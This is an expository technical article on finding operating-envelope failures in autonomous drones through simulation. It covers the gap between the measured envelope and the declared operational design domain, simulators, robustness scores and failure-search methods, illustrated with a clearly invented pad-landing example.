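# Simulation-based search for operating-envelope failures in autonomous drones, and its use in specifications and retraining

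## Drones, learned components and the operating envelope

An autonomous drone is an uncrewed aircraft that flies its mission without a person steering it. In simulation-based search, engineers fly the drone's software through many simulated combinations of weather, light and surroundings, looking for those in which it misses its target or hits something. The method matters most for drones that rely on machine learning, because nobody can tell by inspecting a trained neural network which conditions will make it stop working. Those conditions can be ordinary. Amazon reportedly linked two test crashes of its MK30 delivery drone to a software problem in light rain, according to Engadget's *Amazon puts its drone deliveries on hold following two crash incidents*.

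### From the camera to the motors

Much of the research concerns quadrotors, drones with four propellers that steer by changing the speed of each motor. Extra thrust on one side tilts the craft, and the tilt carries it sideways. The onboard software turns sensor readings into motor speeds many times a second, usually in three stages. Perception uses camera images and other sensor readings to estimate where the drone is and what surrounds it. Planning uses those estimates to choose a path that avoids obstacles. Control compares the drone's motion with the planned path and adjusts the motors to reduce any difference. In *FLYINGTRUST*, a simulated benchmark for quadrotor navigation, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2025) describe this design as dominant. *VIGOR-MPC* (2026) likewise finds that designs that separate perception from control prevail across robotics, including in fast flight.

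Perception and control form a feedback loop, because each motor command moves the drone and changes the next camera image, which in turn affects the next command. The drone may correct a small mistake within a second using the images that follow, or the mistake may carry it to a place where the images are harder to interpret and its mistakes get larger.

Any stage can be a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numerical parameters that training has adjusted to fit example data. Engineers have the least choice in perception. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is no straightforward alternative to deep networks for tasks such as recognising objects in images. In planning, a network can propose the next few waypoints directly from an image, without building a map first. In control,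 a network can learn by trial and error in simulation which motor commands keep the drone on course. A network can also supplement a conventional controller. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes networks that learn from flight data how the real aircraft differs from the physics model, and make landings more accurate by compensating for aerodynamic effects the model leaves out.

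In the most fully learned designs, called "end-to-end", one network maps sensor data directly to motor commands. *E2E-Fly* (2026) argues that skipping the intermediate computations saves time and leaves fewer stages through which errors can spread. According to Li and colleagues, however, such a system is harder to interpret, and hard safety limits are harder to enforce on it. Learned flight has done best in racing. Autonomous drones first beat human champions in 2023, but *SkyDreamer* (2025) identified no end-to-end system that worked from camera images, ran onboard, transferred fully from simulation to a real aircraft and also flew at that level. For a delivery drone, the more natural example is a learned perception stage that feeds a conventional planner and controller.

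### A delivery drone and its landing pad

Landing on a marked pad is a convenient task for studying these problems because drones do it in practice and the requirement is easy to state. *GARL* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for testing such landings, describes the usual sequence. The drone flies towards an approximate satellite position while searching for the marker with its camera. Once it has confirmed the marker's position, it ends its transit flight and descends, correcting its course until it touches down. Drones land this way to deliver parcels and to recharge at docking stations, which can require an accuracy of better than 10 centimetres.

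Fog, dust, rain and snow degrade the camera's image. Snow or fallen leaves can cover the marker, and moisture slightly changes the colour of the ground around it. The height of the sun determines the overall light and whether the marker lies in shadow or under glare.

Suppose a delivery drone has a downward-facing camera. A neural network uses each image to estimate how far the drone is from the centre of the landing pad, and a conventional controller steers to reduce that distance to zero. The drone must touch down within 0.5 metres of the centre without its rotors touching anything on the way. Three conditions vary: the sun is between 5 and 60 degrees above the horizon, visibility in fog ranges from 50 to 1,000 metres, and the wind blows at up to 10 metres per second. The drone and all these numbers are invented.

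### Why nobody can write the network's specification

An engineer can specify that the controller in this example shall reduce the distance to the pad at a certain rate, derive a formula from that requirement, and check the code against the formula. The network has no such specification. The requirement "report the position of the pad" is easy to write, but it refers to an object in the world, whereas the network's input is an array of pixel values, 196,608 of them for a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels. Nobody can state which arrays show a landing marker in fog, and Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, point out that it is hard even to define which arrays are possible photographs.

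Dario and colleagues note that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because they cannot write a full specification and can use examples in its place. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) calls the model a "learned specification derived from data". The system can therefore misbehave even when every line of its code is correct. A code review of the pad-landing network would confirm that it multiplies and adds its parameters correctly, but would not show how it performs in low sun.

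Developers can write a statistical requirement. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) do this for a network that estimates a helicopter's weight at takeoff. The aircraft is crewed, but the difficulty is the same. They could not specify the expected output for a given input, so they require the average error on independent test data to stay below 3% of the maximum takeoff weight. They also require enough test data that, with at least 99% probability, the average error across all the network's intended conditions is within 5% of the tested value.

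A requirement like this is checkable and useful, but an average can hide large errors on individual images. If the invented landing network has a mean error of 5 centimetres over 1,000 test images, it could be wrong by about 5 centimetres on every image, or it could be perfect on 990 and wrong by 5 metres on the other ten. If those ten are the only images with low sun and fog, the network passes its test despite failing every time in those conditions.

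A network's training data is only a rough guide to its limits. Dario and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, explain that a network may handle some inputs quite unlike its training data and may fail on others that closely resemble it. Mathematical proof is also of little help for now. Chakraborty and Bansal judge it impractical to apply formal verification directly to camera-based controllers, because the inputs have too many dimensions and no equation links the drone's position to the image it receives there. Developers therefore have to find the limits by testing.

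### Wrong estimates and crashes

Testing needs a definition of failure, which can apply to a component or to the whole system. A component failure is a wrong output from one part of the system, such as an estimate that puts the pad in the wrong place. A system failure is a breach of the requirement on the whole drone, such as a collision. Chakraborty and Bansal stress that component failures differ greatly in their consequences. They give the example of a fast drone whose vision network makes the same prediction error in an empty hallway and near a wall.

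The invented landing drone makes it possible to work this through. Let *x* be the drone's true sideways distance from the pad's centre, measured eastwards in metres, and let *e* be the error in the network's estimate, so that the controller receives *x* + *e*. The controller moves the drone towards the supposed centre at a speed proportional to the supposed distance, while the wind adds a drift *w* that it does not cancel:

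d*x*/d*t* = −*k*(*x* + *e*) + *w*

If the estimation error and the drift are constant, the drone settles where the right-hand side is zero, at *x* = *w*/*k* − *e*. A constant estimation error therefore shifts the landing position by its full amount.

Set *k* to 0.5 per second and let the network's estimate be steadily 0.4 metres too far west, so that *e* = −0.4. In still air the drone lands 0.4 metres east of the centre. On an open lawn that meets the requirement of 0.5 metres, and the customer notices nothing. Now put the pad in a courtyard with a wall 0.9 metres east of its centre. The rotors reach 0.6 metres from the middle of the drone, which leaves a gap of 0.3 metres at a perfect landing. The same error of 0.4 metres now drives the rotors into the wall. Had the estimate been 0.4 metres too far east instead, the drone would have settled west of the centre, away from the wall, and landed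 safely in the courtyard too. (These numbers are invented, like the drone.)

The effect of an error also depends on when it occurs. If the network errs briefly and displaces the drone by 0.4 metres, the drone uses later images to correct its position, and the displacement shrinks to 0.4·exp(−0.5*t*) metres after *t* seconds. An error six seconds before touchdown is almost harmless because it leaves the drone only 2 centimetres off at landing, but an error one second before touchdown leaves it 24 centimetres off.

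Estimation errors can also combine with other disturbances. A wind drift of 0.1 metres per second shifts the landing point by 0.2 metres on its own, well within the requirement. If the estimation error of 0.4 metres is in the same direction, the drone ends up 0.6 metres off centre, and the landing fails even on the open lawn. A test of the network alone would have recorded the same estimation error in all of these cases.

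Simulated studies show the same pattern with real software. Chakraborty and Bansal studied a taxiing Cessna whose network uses a wing-mounted camera to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the runway's centreline. They counted straying 10 metres or more from the centreline as a system failure. They then computed which starting positions lead to failure, once with the actual network and once with perfect estimates. Some positions failed even with perfect estimates, so a system can fail without a component failing. The actual network enlarged the failing region, especially near the runway's edges. When the aircraft was close to an edge and pointing away from the centre, little of the runway was in view, so the estimates were worst where the aircraft had the least room for error.

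In *SCALOFT*, Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025) inserted faults into a simulated quadrotor surveying a mine. When they delayed the detection of a person by three seconds, the drone failed to slow down as required. When they made the software register a false collision every 20 seconds, the drone hit a wall. False alarms can therefore be unsafe, even though they might seem cautious. These small demonstrations used hand-picked faults and did not measure how often such faults occur, but they show that judging a component error requires following its effects through the rest of the flight.

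### What the drone can do and what its developer declares

The operating envelope is the set of conditions in which the drone has been found to meet its requirements. It is measured for the whole system, so it changes if the same software runs on a heavier airframe or the same drone flies in a tighter courtyard. Li and colleagues paired 36 quadrotor designs, half of them real and half interpolated between real ones, with seven simulated scenes. Success depended on both the layout of the scene and the aircraft's thrust and turning ability.

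The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which the developer declares the system, or one part of it, fit for use. The idea comes from the car industry, where it describes the whole vehicle. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls the conditions for the whole system the "operational domain" and keeps "ODD" for the more detailed conditions that apply to the learned part. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) warn readers about this difference in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. The meaning of "envelope" also varies. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) uses "operational envelope" for the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, which are declared rather than measured.

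The declared set and the measured set can each contain conditions that the other lacks. Suppose the developer of the invented delivery drone declares it fit to operate with the sun at least 10 degrees above the horizon, visibility of at least 100 metres and wind of up to 8 metres per second. Tests then show that it lands correctly throughout that range, except when the sun is below 20 degrees and visibility is below 200 metres at the same time, because glare in the fog washes out the marker. Tests also show that it lands correctly in clear air with wind of 9 metres per second, which is above the declared limit.

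The foggy sunrise is inside the ODD but outside the envelope. This is the dangerous mismatch, because the developer has told the operator that the drone may fly in those conditions. Excluding the clear, windy day from the ODD, although it is inside the envelope, only means that the drone misses some deliveries it could have made. Conditions that nobody has tested are not part of the envelope, even if the drone would cope with them.

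The example also shows the envelope's shape. The declared ODD is a box, with one limit for each condition. The envelope extends a little beyond that box on windy days in clear air, but excludes the corner where low sun and fog combine. Any single limit on sun or fog that removed that corner would also exclude safe conditions. A developer can either declare a narrower ODD or improve the network until the envelope includes the missing corner. Valot and colleagues allow for the first option in their helicopter work, where the ODD may be narrower than the range of the sensors because some regions have too little data or the network behaves poorly there. Rules then mark the network's output as invalid outside the narrowed ODD.

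### From a failure to a retrained drone

Both responses are part of a repeating process. First, a program generates scenarios, each a fully specified simulated flight, and searches for a counterexample, a scenario in which the drone breaks its requirement. For the delivery drone, this might be a landing at sunrise in fog that ends a metre from the pad. Engineers then trace the failure to the glare, the network, the controller or some combination of these. They map the surrounding conditions to see how far the failing region extends, and confirm the result by flying some of the scenarios with a real drone. They write these bounds into a specification that covers the ODD, the training data the network needs and a runtime monitor. The monitor is onboard software that detects when the drone is leaving its envelope and triggers a safe response, such as climbing away. Next, the engineers gather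 images from the failing conditions and label each with the pad's true position, often automatically, since a simulator already holds that position. They add these images to the training set and retrain the network. Then they test the new version on the conditions where the old one failed and on those it already handled, and the search begins again.

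## Setting up a simulated flight test

A simulated flight test needs flight software, a simulator to run it in, a set of conditions, and a requirement the flight must meet to pass. In the toolkit described in *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019), the user supplies working code for perception and control, a model of how the vehicle moves, a description of the surroundings, and the requirement. The toolkit sends one set of conditions at a time to the simulator, which returns a record of the run, and a monitoring program scores that record. The toolkit does not depend on the simulator's internal workings, so engineers can replace a crude simulator with a realistic one and keep the rest of the test.

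### Scenario parameters

A scenario parameter is a quantity that the search may change from one simulated flight to the next. The invented delivery drone has three: the height of the sun, the visibility and the wind speed. The search changes these conditions instead of individual pixel values, because searching over pixels would mostly produce images that no camera could take. The simulator draws each image from the chosen conditions, so every image shows a plausible courtyard. Each failure also comes with a description that an engineer can act on, such as "sun at 12 degrees, visibility 150 metres".

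The search cannot find a failure that depends on something nobody varied. Dreossi and colleagues tested a simulated self-driving car that had to steer around traffic cones and a broken-down car. They varied the objects' positions, the self-driving car's speed and reaction time, and the broken-down car's colour. The search found that the neural network missed the cones when the broken-down car behind them was orange, so the self-driving car changed lanes too late and crashed. The same search could have run for weeks without finding this failure if the colour had been fixed at blue.

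Test parameters can come from accident reports or from a system's requirements. Dreossi and colleagues rebuilt a real collision from 2017 and varied the cars' starting positions around the reported ones. In *An Experience Report on Requirements-Driven Model-Based Synthetic Vision Testing*, Murschitz, Zendel and colleagues tested a camera system that detects other air traffic from a light aircraft. They took their test ranges from the system's requirements, which limited it to daylight, altitudes of 200 to 2,000 metres and speeds of 100 to 200 kilometres per hour.

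A search for the edge of the operating envelope needs to cover wider ranges of conditions than the declared ones. The hypothetical developer could learn that the delivery drone still lands correctly above the declared wind limit only by testing it there.

Some combinations of values cannot occur. In London, the sun reaches about 62 degrees above the horizon in the south on the longest day, but it is never higher than about 31 degrees when it is due east. A test that samples the sun's height and compass direction separately will produce shadows that never occur in London. Sampling a date and time and calculating both angles from them avoids this.

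Murschitz and colleagues write such constraints as explicit rules, for example that planes fly forwards and that an overtaking aircraft starts behind the one it overtakes. They spread their samples evenly through the ranges and check each one against the rules with a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. They redraw invalid samples. After repeated failures, they use the solver to construct a valid case. If it finds none, the rules contradict one another.

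### Describing scenarios in Scenic

Scenic is a programming language for specifying such ranges and rules. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes (*Scenic*, 2020), and each sample is one concrete scene to simulate. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, gives quantities such as target speed and braking force as ranges, so one short program covers many scenarios.

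Early versions of Scenic were of little use for drones because they treated the world as flat. *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (Vin, Kashiwa et al., 2023) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner under a table, which the old version rejected as a collision because their outlines overlapped when seen from above. It would have rejected a drone hovering over its landing pad for the same reason. Version 3 uses the objects' three-dimensional shapes. It also traces rays from the viewer to each object to check whether something else blocks the view.

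In plain language, a program for the pad landing could read as follows (the numbers are again invented):

```
Sun:         between 5 and 60 degrees high, every value equally likely
Visibility:  between 50 and 1,000 metres, every value equally likely
Wind:        between 0 and 10 metres per second, every value equally likely
Pad:         flat on the courtyard floor
Wall:        between 0.9 and 3 metres east of the pad's centre
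Drone:       15 to 25 metres above the floor, up to 5 metres to one side

Require:     no two objects overlap at the start
Require:     no object blocks the camera's view of the pad at the start
Require:     if visibility is below 200 metres, wind is below 3 metres per second
```

The last rule is based on the assumption that strong wind disperses thick fog. This is usually true inland, but sea fog can persist in a fresh breeze, so at a coastal site the rule would exclude real conditions from the test.

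The rule also makes foggy scenes rarer. Without it, about 16% of the sampled scenes have visibility below 200 metres. If the program discards every scene that breaks the rule, that share falls to about 5%, because most of the foggy scenes had too much wind. An engineer worried about fog can compensate by sampling visibility on a logarithmic scale, which gives each doubling of the distance the same weight and puts 46% of the scenes below 200 metres before the rule applies. These percentages only determine how the simulated flights are divided among conditions, and are not meant to match real weather.

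Scenic's rules can also apply to what happens during a flight. Vin and colleagues wanted difficult images for a self-driving car, so they required that a crossing car stay hidden until it was less than 75 metres away. For the delivery drone, a similar rule could keep the pad out of sight behind a tree until the last 10 metres of the descent. Although these rules use the word "require", they only define which flights count as tests, and flights that break them are discarded. A remaining flight passes if it meets the separate requirement on the drone.

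Each simulator needs its own connection to Scenic. Scenic's *Supported Simulators* lists several, including the driving simulator CARLA and a simple built-in physics program for debugging. *GzScenic* (2021) added scene generation for Gazebo, a simulator that drone developers often use, but Scenic could not yet arrange objects in three dimensions at the time.

### Running the drone's own software

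The test should run the software that will fly on the real drone in closed-loop simulation, where the drone's outputs change what its sensors detect next. Tests on recorded data can miss serious failures. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a network to imitate an expert pilot program that flew a simulated quadrotor through forests. On recorded flights that the network had not seen, its velocity commands differed from the expert's by a median of only 0.02 metres per second, but when it flew the drone itself, it completed none of 60 missions. The network had learned to repeat its previous command and almost ignore the camera. This produced small errors on the recordings, where the expert's next command is nearly always close to the last one, but it did not correct the drone's drift when the network was flying.

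A flight also depends on random factors such as gusts and sensor noise. The simulator generates these from a number called the random seed, so a scenario is fully specified only if it includes the seed. Lee used fixed seeds to generate 36 test forests and five missions in each. Six later versions of the network, which Lee trained with additional corrections from the expert, all flew the same 180 missions, so differences in a mission's results came mainly from the software.

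### PX4 and Gazebo

PX4 is open-source flight-control software that runs on many real drones. In software-in-the-loop simulation, developers run it on an ordinary computer and connect it to a simulator in place of the aircraft. Gazebo, an open-source robotics simulator, calculates the sensor readings and sends them to PX4, which returns motor commands. Gazebo then simulates the drone's motion over a short time step, and the exchange repeats.

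This combination is good at testing control. According to PX4's *Gazebo Simulation*, it comes with ready-made worlds for precision landing, wind and a moving platform. The landing world is an empty flat surface with a marker. It has no wet leaves or low sun, so it would reveal little about how well the network finds the pad. Gazebo applies wind as a force on the drone and does not calculate how air swirls around courtyard walls. For better aerodynamics, PX4's *Community Supported Simulators* lists JSBSim, which can model flight from wind-tunnel data.

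According to PX4's documentation, simulations can run at around 6 to 10 times real time on a powerful desktop computer and 3 to 4 times on a laptop. At 8 times real time, a one-minute landing takes 7.5 seconds. Testing every combination of ten values for each of the delivery drone's three parameters would take 1,000 flights, or about two hours. With six parameters, it would take a million flights and 87 days, so engineers use search algorithms instead.

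Running the simulator faster than real time can distort the test of a neural network. PX4 and Gazebo advance in lockstep, so neither runs ahead of the other, but a network running beside them still needs the same amount of real time to process each image. In Lee's tests, 95% of decisions took about 33 milliseconds or less. If the simulator runs at 8 times real time and does not wait for the network, a 33-millisecond delay becomes 0.26 seconds of simulated flight, and the drone may crash because of the delay rather than the weather. For later tests with the onboard computer, Lee therefore plans to run the simulator at real time and discard any flight in which it falls more than 2% behind.

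Gazebo is well maintained in 2026, and its release schedule lists support for the Harmonic version until May 2029 and for the newer Jetty until May 2031. Open Robotics' *Gazebo Classic 11 has reached end-of-life* announced that the older program, Gazebo Classic, receives no more fixes. PX4's Gazebo guide lists Harmonic, Ionic and Jetty as supported on a recent version of Linux, but PX4's release notes for version 1.17 name only Harmonic as supported and automatically tested. Harmonic is therefore the safest choice for a new project.

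### Simulators with realistic images

A test of the pad-finding network needs better images. AirSim, an open-source drone simulator, draws them with Unreal Engine, software made for video games. Artists or programs build the courtyard from three-dimensional shapes, give each surface a material and place the lights. The engine then calculates shadows, reflections and haze for any camera position. Nvidia's Isaac Sim does the same with the company's own renderer. These simulators suit the sun and fog parameters well because an engineer can move the sun without changing the courtyard.

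The simulated images contain only what someone modelled. If no one modelled wet paving stones, a search over sun angles will not find glare from a puddle. The weather settings have the same limit. *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2025) describes scripts that set the weather, the drone type and starting position, and notes that the weather's realism depends on the simulator. Two simulators may render the same fog setting quite differently.

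Realistic images also take more computing power. According to PX4's list of community simulators, AirSim needs a significantly more powerful computer than the others described there. Lee's forest flights used a modest set-up, with three copies of PX4 and Gazebo running side by side on one rented machine with 16 virtual processors and a graphics card. The camera images were small, at 160 by 128 pixels.

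AirSim is a poor choice for new work in 2026. *CARLA-Air* (2026) reports that the original AirSim project is now archived, and PX4 cautions that AirSim may not work with current versions of the flight software. *CARLA-Air* offers an alternative that flies drones in CARLA's streets and traffic. Another option is AirSim's successor, Project AirSim, whose guide *Using a PX4 Controller as Software-In-The-Loop (SITL)* explains how to connect it to PX4. Lee's test protocol assigns the photorealistic tests to Isaac Sim, but Lee has so far run only the Gazebo part.

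### Scenes reconstructed from video

Developers can also film the real courtyard and use a program to reconstruct it as a neural radiance field, a network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. To draw one pixel, the program follows a line from the camera into the scene, queries the network at many points along it and blends the results. Training adjusts the network until the images it produces match the frames of the video. Because every pixel requires many queries, drawing an image this way is slow unless the developer uses a faster variant.

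Gaussian splatting replaces the network with a very large number of soft-edged blobs, often more than a million. Each blob has a position, a shape, an opacity and a colour that can change with the viewing direction. To draw a view, the program projects every blob onto the image, where it becomes a soft oval patch or "splat". It sorts the splats by distance and blends them from front to back. If *c*₁, *c*₂, … are the colours of the splats at one pixel, nearest first, and *a*₁, *a*₂, … are their opacities there, the pixel's colour is

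*C* = *c*₁*a*₁ + *c*₂*a*₂(1 − *a*₁) + *c*₃*a*₃(1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) + …

Each splat's contribution is therefore scaled by the fraction of light that passes through the splats in front of it. Suppose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A white splat with opacity 0.6 lies in front of a dark splat with brightness 0.2 and opacity 0.5, and behind both is a solid grey wall with brightness 0.5. The pixel's brightness is (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2) + (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.74. A graphics card can do this arithmetic for a whole image many times a second, which makes the method practical for closed-loop simulation.

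The result can look much like the real courtyard, including stains and clutter that an artist would probably leave out. But the scene also keeps the lighting of the video, such as the shadows in a courtyard filmed at noon. To test the delivery drone at sunrise, its developer would have to film the courtyard again at that hour or use additional software to change the lighting. Views far from the filmed path often look smeared or have holes. The blobs also have no physics and no solid surfaces for the drone to hit, so the developer has to add collision shapes and take the drone's motion from another simulator. Some tools, such as FalconGym 2.0, let users edit the reconstructed scene.

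Fitting a scene typically takes minutes to hours, after which each image takes little compute to render. Like the software, the scene needs upkeep, because the recording becomes outdated when someone repaints the wall or moves the pad.

No single simulator suits all three of the delivery drone's parameters. Gazebo is enough for a first test of wind if the simulation uses the pad's true position instead of the network's estimate. Testing sun and fog requires a renderer with adjustable light. A reconstruction is most useful for checking whether the network works in a particular courtyard.

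### The robustness score

The last input is the requirement. A simple verdict of pass or fail gives a search no sign of whether it is getting closer to a failure, so engineers use a robustness score, a number that is positive if the flight met the requirement and negative if it broke it. The size of the number shows by how much. Take the requirement "stay at least 1.5 metres from every obstacle", and let *d*(*t*) be the distance to the nearest obstacle at time *t*. The score is the smallest margin during the flight:

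*ρ* = min over *t* of (*d*(*t*) − 1.5)

A flight whose closest approach is 1.9 metres scores +0.4, and one that comes within 1.1 metres scores −0.4. Flights that score +0.4 and +0.1 both pass, but the second came closer to failing, so a search can look for worse cases near it.

Temporal logic, a notation for conditions that unfold over time, extends this to more complicated requirements with operators such as "always" and "eventually". An "always" requirement is scored by its minimum over time, because one bad moment breaks it, and an "eventually" requirement by its maximum, because one good moment meets it. Vin and colleagues required their simulated vacuum cleaner to cover more than a third of a room within five minutes. The score is the largest share covered in that time minus one third, so a robot that cleans 30% of the floor scores about −0.03. They ran 25 simulations for each number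 of toys on the floor. The average score fell as they added toys, and with 16 toys up to 44% of the runs failed.

When a flight has to meet two requirements at once, its combined score is the smaller of the two individual scores. The delivery drone must touch down within 0.5 metres of the pad's centre, and its rotors must not reach the wall. In the earlier courtyard example, the network's error shifts the landing point 0.4 metres to the east, so the landing score is 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1. The wall is 0.9 metres east of the pad's centre and the rotors reach 0.6 metres from the middle of the drone, so the wall score is 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.1. The combined score is therefore −0.1, and the flight fails. If the drone lands 0.4 metres to the west instead, the two scores are +0.1 and +0.7, and the flight passes with a combined score of +0.1.

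Taking the minimum works badly if the scores have different units. Suppose a flight has to finish within 90 seconds and stay at least 1.5 metres from obstacles, and it arrives 3 seconds late after passing 1.1 metres from a tree. The scores are −3 and −0.4, so the minimum reflects only the lateness and not the near miss. Dividing each score by its limit gives −0.03 and −0.27, so the minimum now reflects the near miss. The choice of scale affects which failures a search targets, but not whether a flight passes.

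### What a badly chosen requirement hides

A drone can easily satisfy a requirement that covers only clearance by not completing its mission. Lee added a safety program that overrode the network when the drone came too close to a tree. Crashes fell from 72.2% of missions to 22.2%, but the share of missions that ran out of time rose from 2.8% to 23.3%, partly because the drone now stopped or backed away where it would previously have crashed. With the safety program, 77.8% of missions would have met a requirement that forbade only crashes, but 52.2% met Lee's requirement, which also included reaching the last waypoint in time.

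Landing requirements also need careful wording. A drone that flies across the pad and lands elsewhere would still satisfy "Eventually come within 0.5 metres of the pad's centre". The requirement must specify that the drone be on the ground and near the centre at the same moment, before a deadline. A requirement can also be too strict. If the 1.5-metre clearance rule applied to the courtyard landing, even a perfect touchdown would fail with a score of −0.6, because the wall is only 0.9 metres from the centre. Every flight would then count as a counterexample, and the search would not show how fog or sun affects the landing.

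Scores can also fail to distinguish between failures. The −0.1 in the courtyard example is an overlap, which is possible only if the drone can pass through the wall. In a simulator with solid walls, the flight ends at contact and the gap never falls below zero. Lee's results show a similar effect. Lee counted a collision when the centre of the drone came within 0.35 metres of a trunk, and the median closest approach was 0.35 metres for each of the six later versions of the network when flown without the safety program. A drone that grazed a tree and one that hit it at full speed would get the same score. Engineers can tell them apart by adding the speed at impact to the score.

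## Methods for searching for failures

A search method determines which scenarios to simulate. The simplest methods fix all the scenarios in advance, while others use the scores of earlier flights to select later scenarios. The right method depends on how long a simulated flight takes, how many scenario parameters there are, and whether the engineers want to find the worst failure, find the most probable one, or map all of them.

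### Random and evenly spread sampling

Random sampling needs only a range for each parameter. A program draws values from the ranges, simulates the flight and records the score. No flight depends on another's result, so hundreds can run at once, and the share that fail is a fair estimate of how often the drone fails under the sampled conditions.

Random search works poorly when the failing region is small. The invented delivery drone fails when the sun is below 20 degrees and visibility is below 200 metres. This region fills about 4% of the test ranges, so a random search needs 23 flights on average to hit it. If the region were ten times narrower in each direction, the search would need about 2,300 flights, or almost five hours at 7.5 seconds per flight. Chakraborty and Bansal had this problem with their taxiing aircraft, where one kind of failure began only from a few scattered starting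 positions and a random search took an average of 145 simulations to find one example.

Random points also clump. If 20 random flights fall on a range divided into 20 equal cells, about seven cells stay empty. A Halton sequence spreads the points more evenly. To get the *n*th value of the first parameter, the program writes *n* in binary, reverses the digits and puts them after the binary point. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 10 and 11 in binary, so they become 0.1, 0.01 and 0.11, or 1/2, 1/4 and 3/4. Each new value lands in a gap between the earlier ones. The second parameter uses base 3, the third base 5, and so on through the prime numbers. For the delivery drone, the first flight would have the sun at 32.5 degrees, visibility of 367 metres and wind of 2 metres per second.

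With many parameters, Halton points are no longer evenly spread. The ninth and tenth parameters use bases 23 and 29, and their first 22 pairs of values all lie on one straight line, so a short test would never combine a high value of one with a low value of the other. Scrambling the digits reduces this problem. But the results of earlier flights, even those that almost failed, still have no effect on which conditions a Halton search tests next.

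### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method samples conditions at random, then after each round shifts the sampling towards those that produced the worst scores. It needs a probability distribution for each parameter and a robustness score that distinguishes a narrow pass from a comfortable one. It returns a set of failures and a final distribution that shows roughly where they lie.

One round on the pad landing could go as follows, with the wind held at 2 metres per second and invented scores in metres. The program draws ten flights evenly from the full ranges:

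| Flight | Sun (degrees) | Visibility (metres) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 840 | +0.44 |
| 2 | 33 | 610 | +0.38 |
| 3 | 41 | 130 | +0.24 |
| 4 | 13 | 310 | +0.09 |
| 5 | 58 | 450 | +0.42 |
| 6 | 27 | 930 | +0.40 |
| 7 | 16 | 230 | +0.04 |
| 8 | 8 | 760 | +0.21 |
| 9 | 22 | 150 | +0.06 |
| 10 | 36 | 370 | +0.33 |

All ten flights pass. The program keeps the three with the lowest scores, flights 4, 7 and 9, and fits a bell curve to each of their parameters. The curve for sun angle has a mean of 17 degrees and a standard deviation of 3.7 degrees, and the curve for visibility has a mean of 230 metres and a standard deviation of 65 metres. The program then draws the next ten flights from these curves instead of the original ranges. This raises each flight's chance of falling in the failing corner from 4% to about 25%, so the second round will probably contain two or three failures.

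The same narrowing can make the search miss failures. Three flights are too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably, and if their conditions happen to be similar, the curves become so narrow that the search never samples anything else. Engineers usually guard against this by moving the curves only part of the way towards the new estimates in each round. Two separate failing regions cause a different problem. If the drone fails both in fog at sunrise and in strong wind at noon, a single bell curve either settles on one region and misses the other, or centres on the safe conditions between them.

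### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation uses some extra computation to choose each flight, so it suits simulations that take minutes each. It fits a surrogate model, a fast approximation of the simulator, to the flights so far. This model is usually a Gaussian process, which gives each untried scenario a predicted score and a standard deviation for that prediction. The standard deviation is small near scenarios already simulated and large far from them.

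The program then picks the scenario that could plausibly have the lowest score, for example the one with the lowest value of the prediction minus two standard deviations. Suppose scenario A has a predicted score of +0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and scenario B has +0.25 with 0.15. This gives +0.06 for A and −0.05 for B, so the program flies B, although A has the lower prediction. It adds the result to its data, refits the model and chooses again. At the end, the engineers have the failures it found and a predicted score for every point in the ranges.

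The Gaussian process normally assumes that similar scenarios have similar scores. Obstacle avoidance often breaks that assumption, since moving a tree by a few centimetres may make a drone pass it on the right instead of the left. The method also loses its advantage as the number of parameters grows. Beyond ten or twenty, nearly every scenario is too far from every flight already run for the model to predict its score well. The method works best with a short list of numbers as input, which is another reason to search over scenario parameters instead of images. Chakraborty and Bansal see no obvious way to reduce colour images to a few informative features.

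### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search keeps a population of scenarios, discards those in which the drone scores best, and replaces them with altered versions of the rest. Mutation alters a scenario by changing a value slightly, while crossover combines values from two scenarios. For example, crossing flights 7 and 9 in the table gives a landing with the sun at 16 degrees and visibility of 150 metres, which lies in the failing corner.

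Evolutionary search only needs to rank scenarios by score, so sudden jumps in the scores harm it less than they harm Bayesian optimisation. It can also handle scenarios that don't fit a fixed-length list of numbers, such as a field with any number of obstacles. However, it often needs hundreds or thousands of simulated flights, and its population tends to fill with variants of the best-scoring scenario.

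### Surrealist: starting from a real flight

A search can also start from a real flight. Surrealist, a test generator described in detail in MazraehKhatiri (2026), *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, first rebuilds a logged flight in simulation by adjusting obstacles until the simulated drone follows the same path as the real one. It then moves, resizes and rotates the obstacles to make the scenario harder. A companion program, Aerialist, runs the tests. It reads a file that describes the drone, the mission and the obstacles, starts the simulation, and collects the flight logs. It can run several copies of a test in parallel, because PX4 and Gazebo do not produce exactly the same flight twice.

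Both phases use the same greedy search, which keeps only the best scenario found so far and changes one property at a time. To place an obstacle, for example, the program tries moving it 4 metres in each direction. If one move improves the score, the program keeps it and continues in that direction. After more than five successes in a row, it doubles the step size. If neither move helps, it halves the step size. When changing a property no longer improves the score, the program moves on to the next property.

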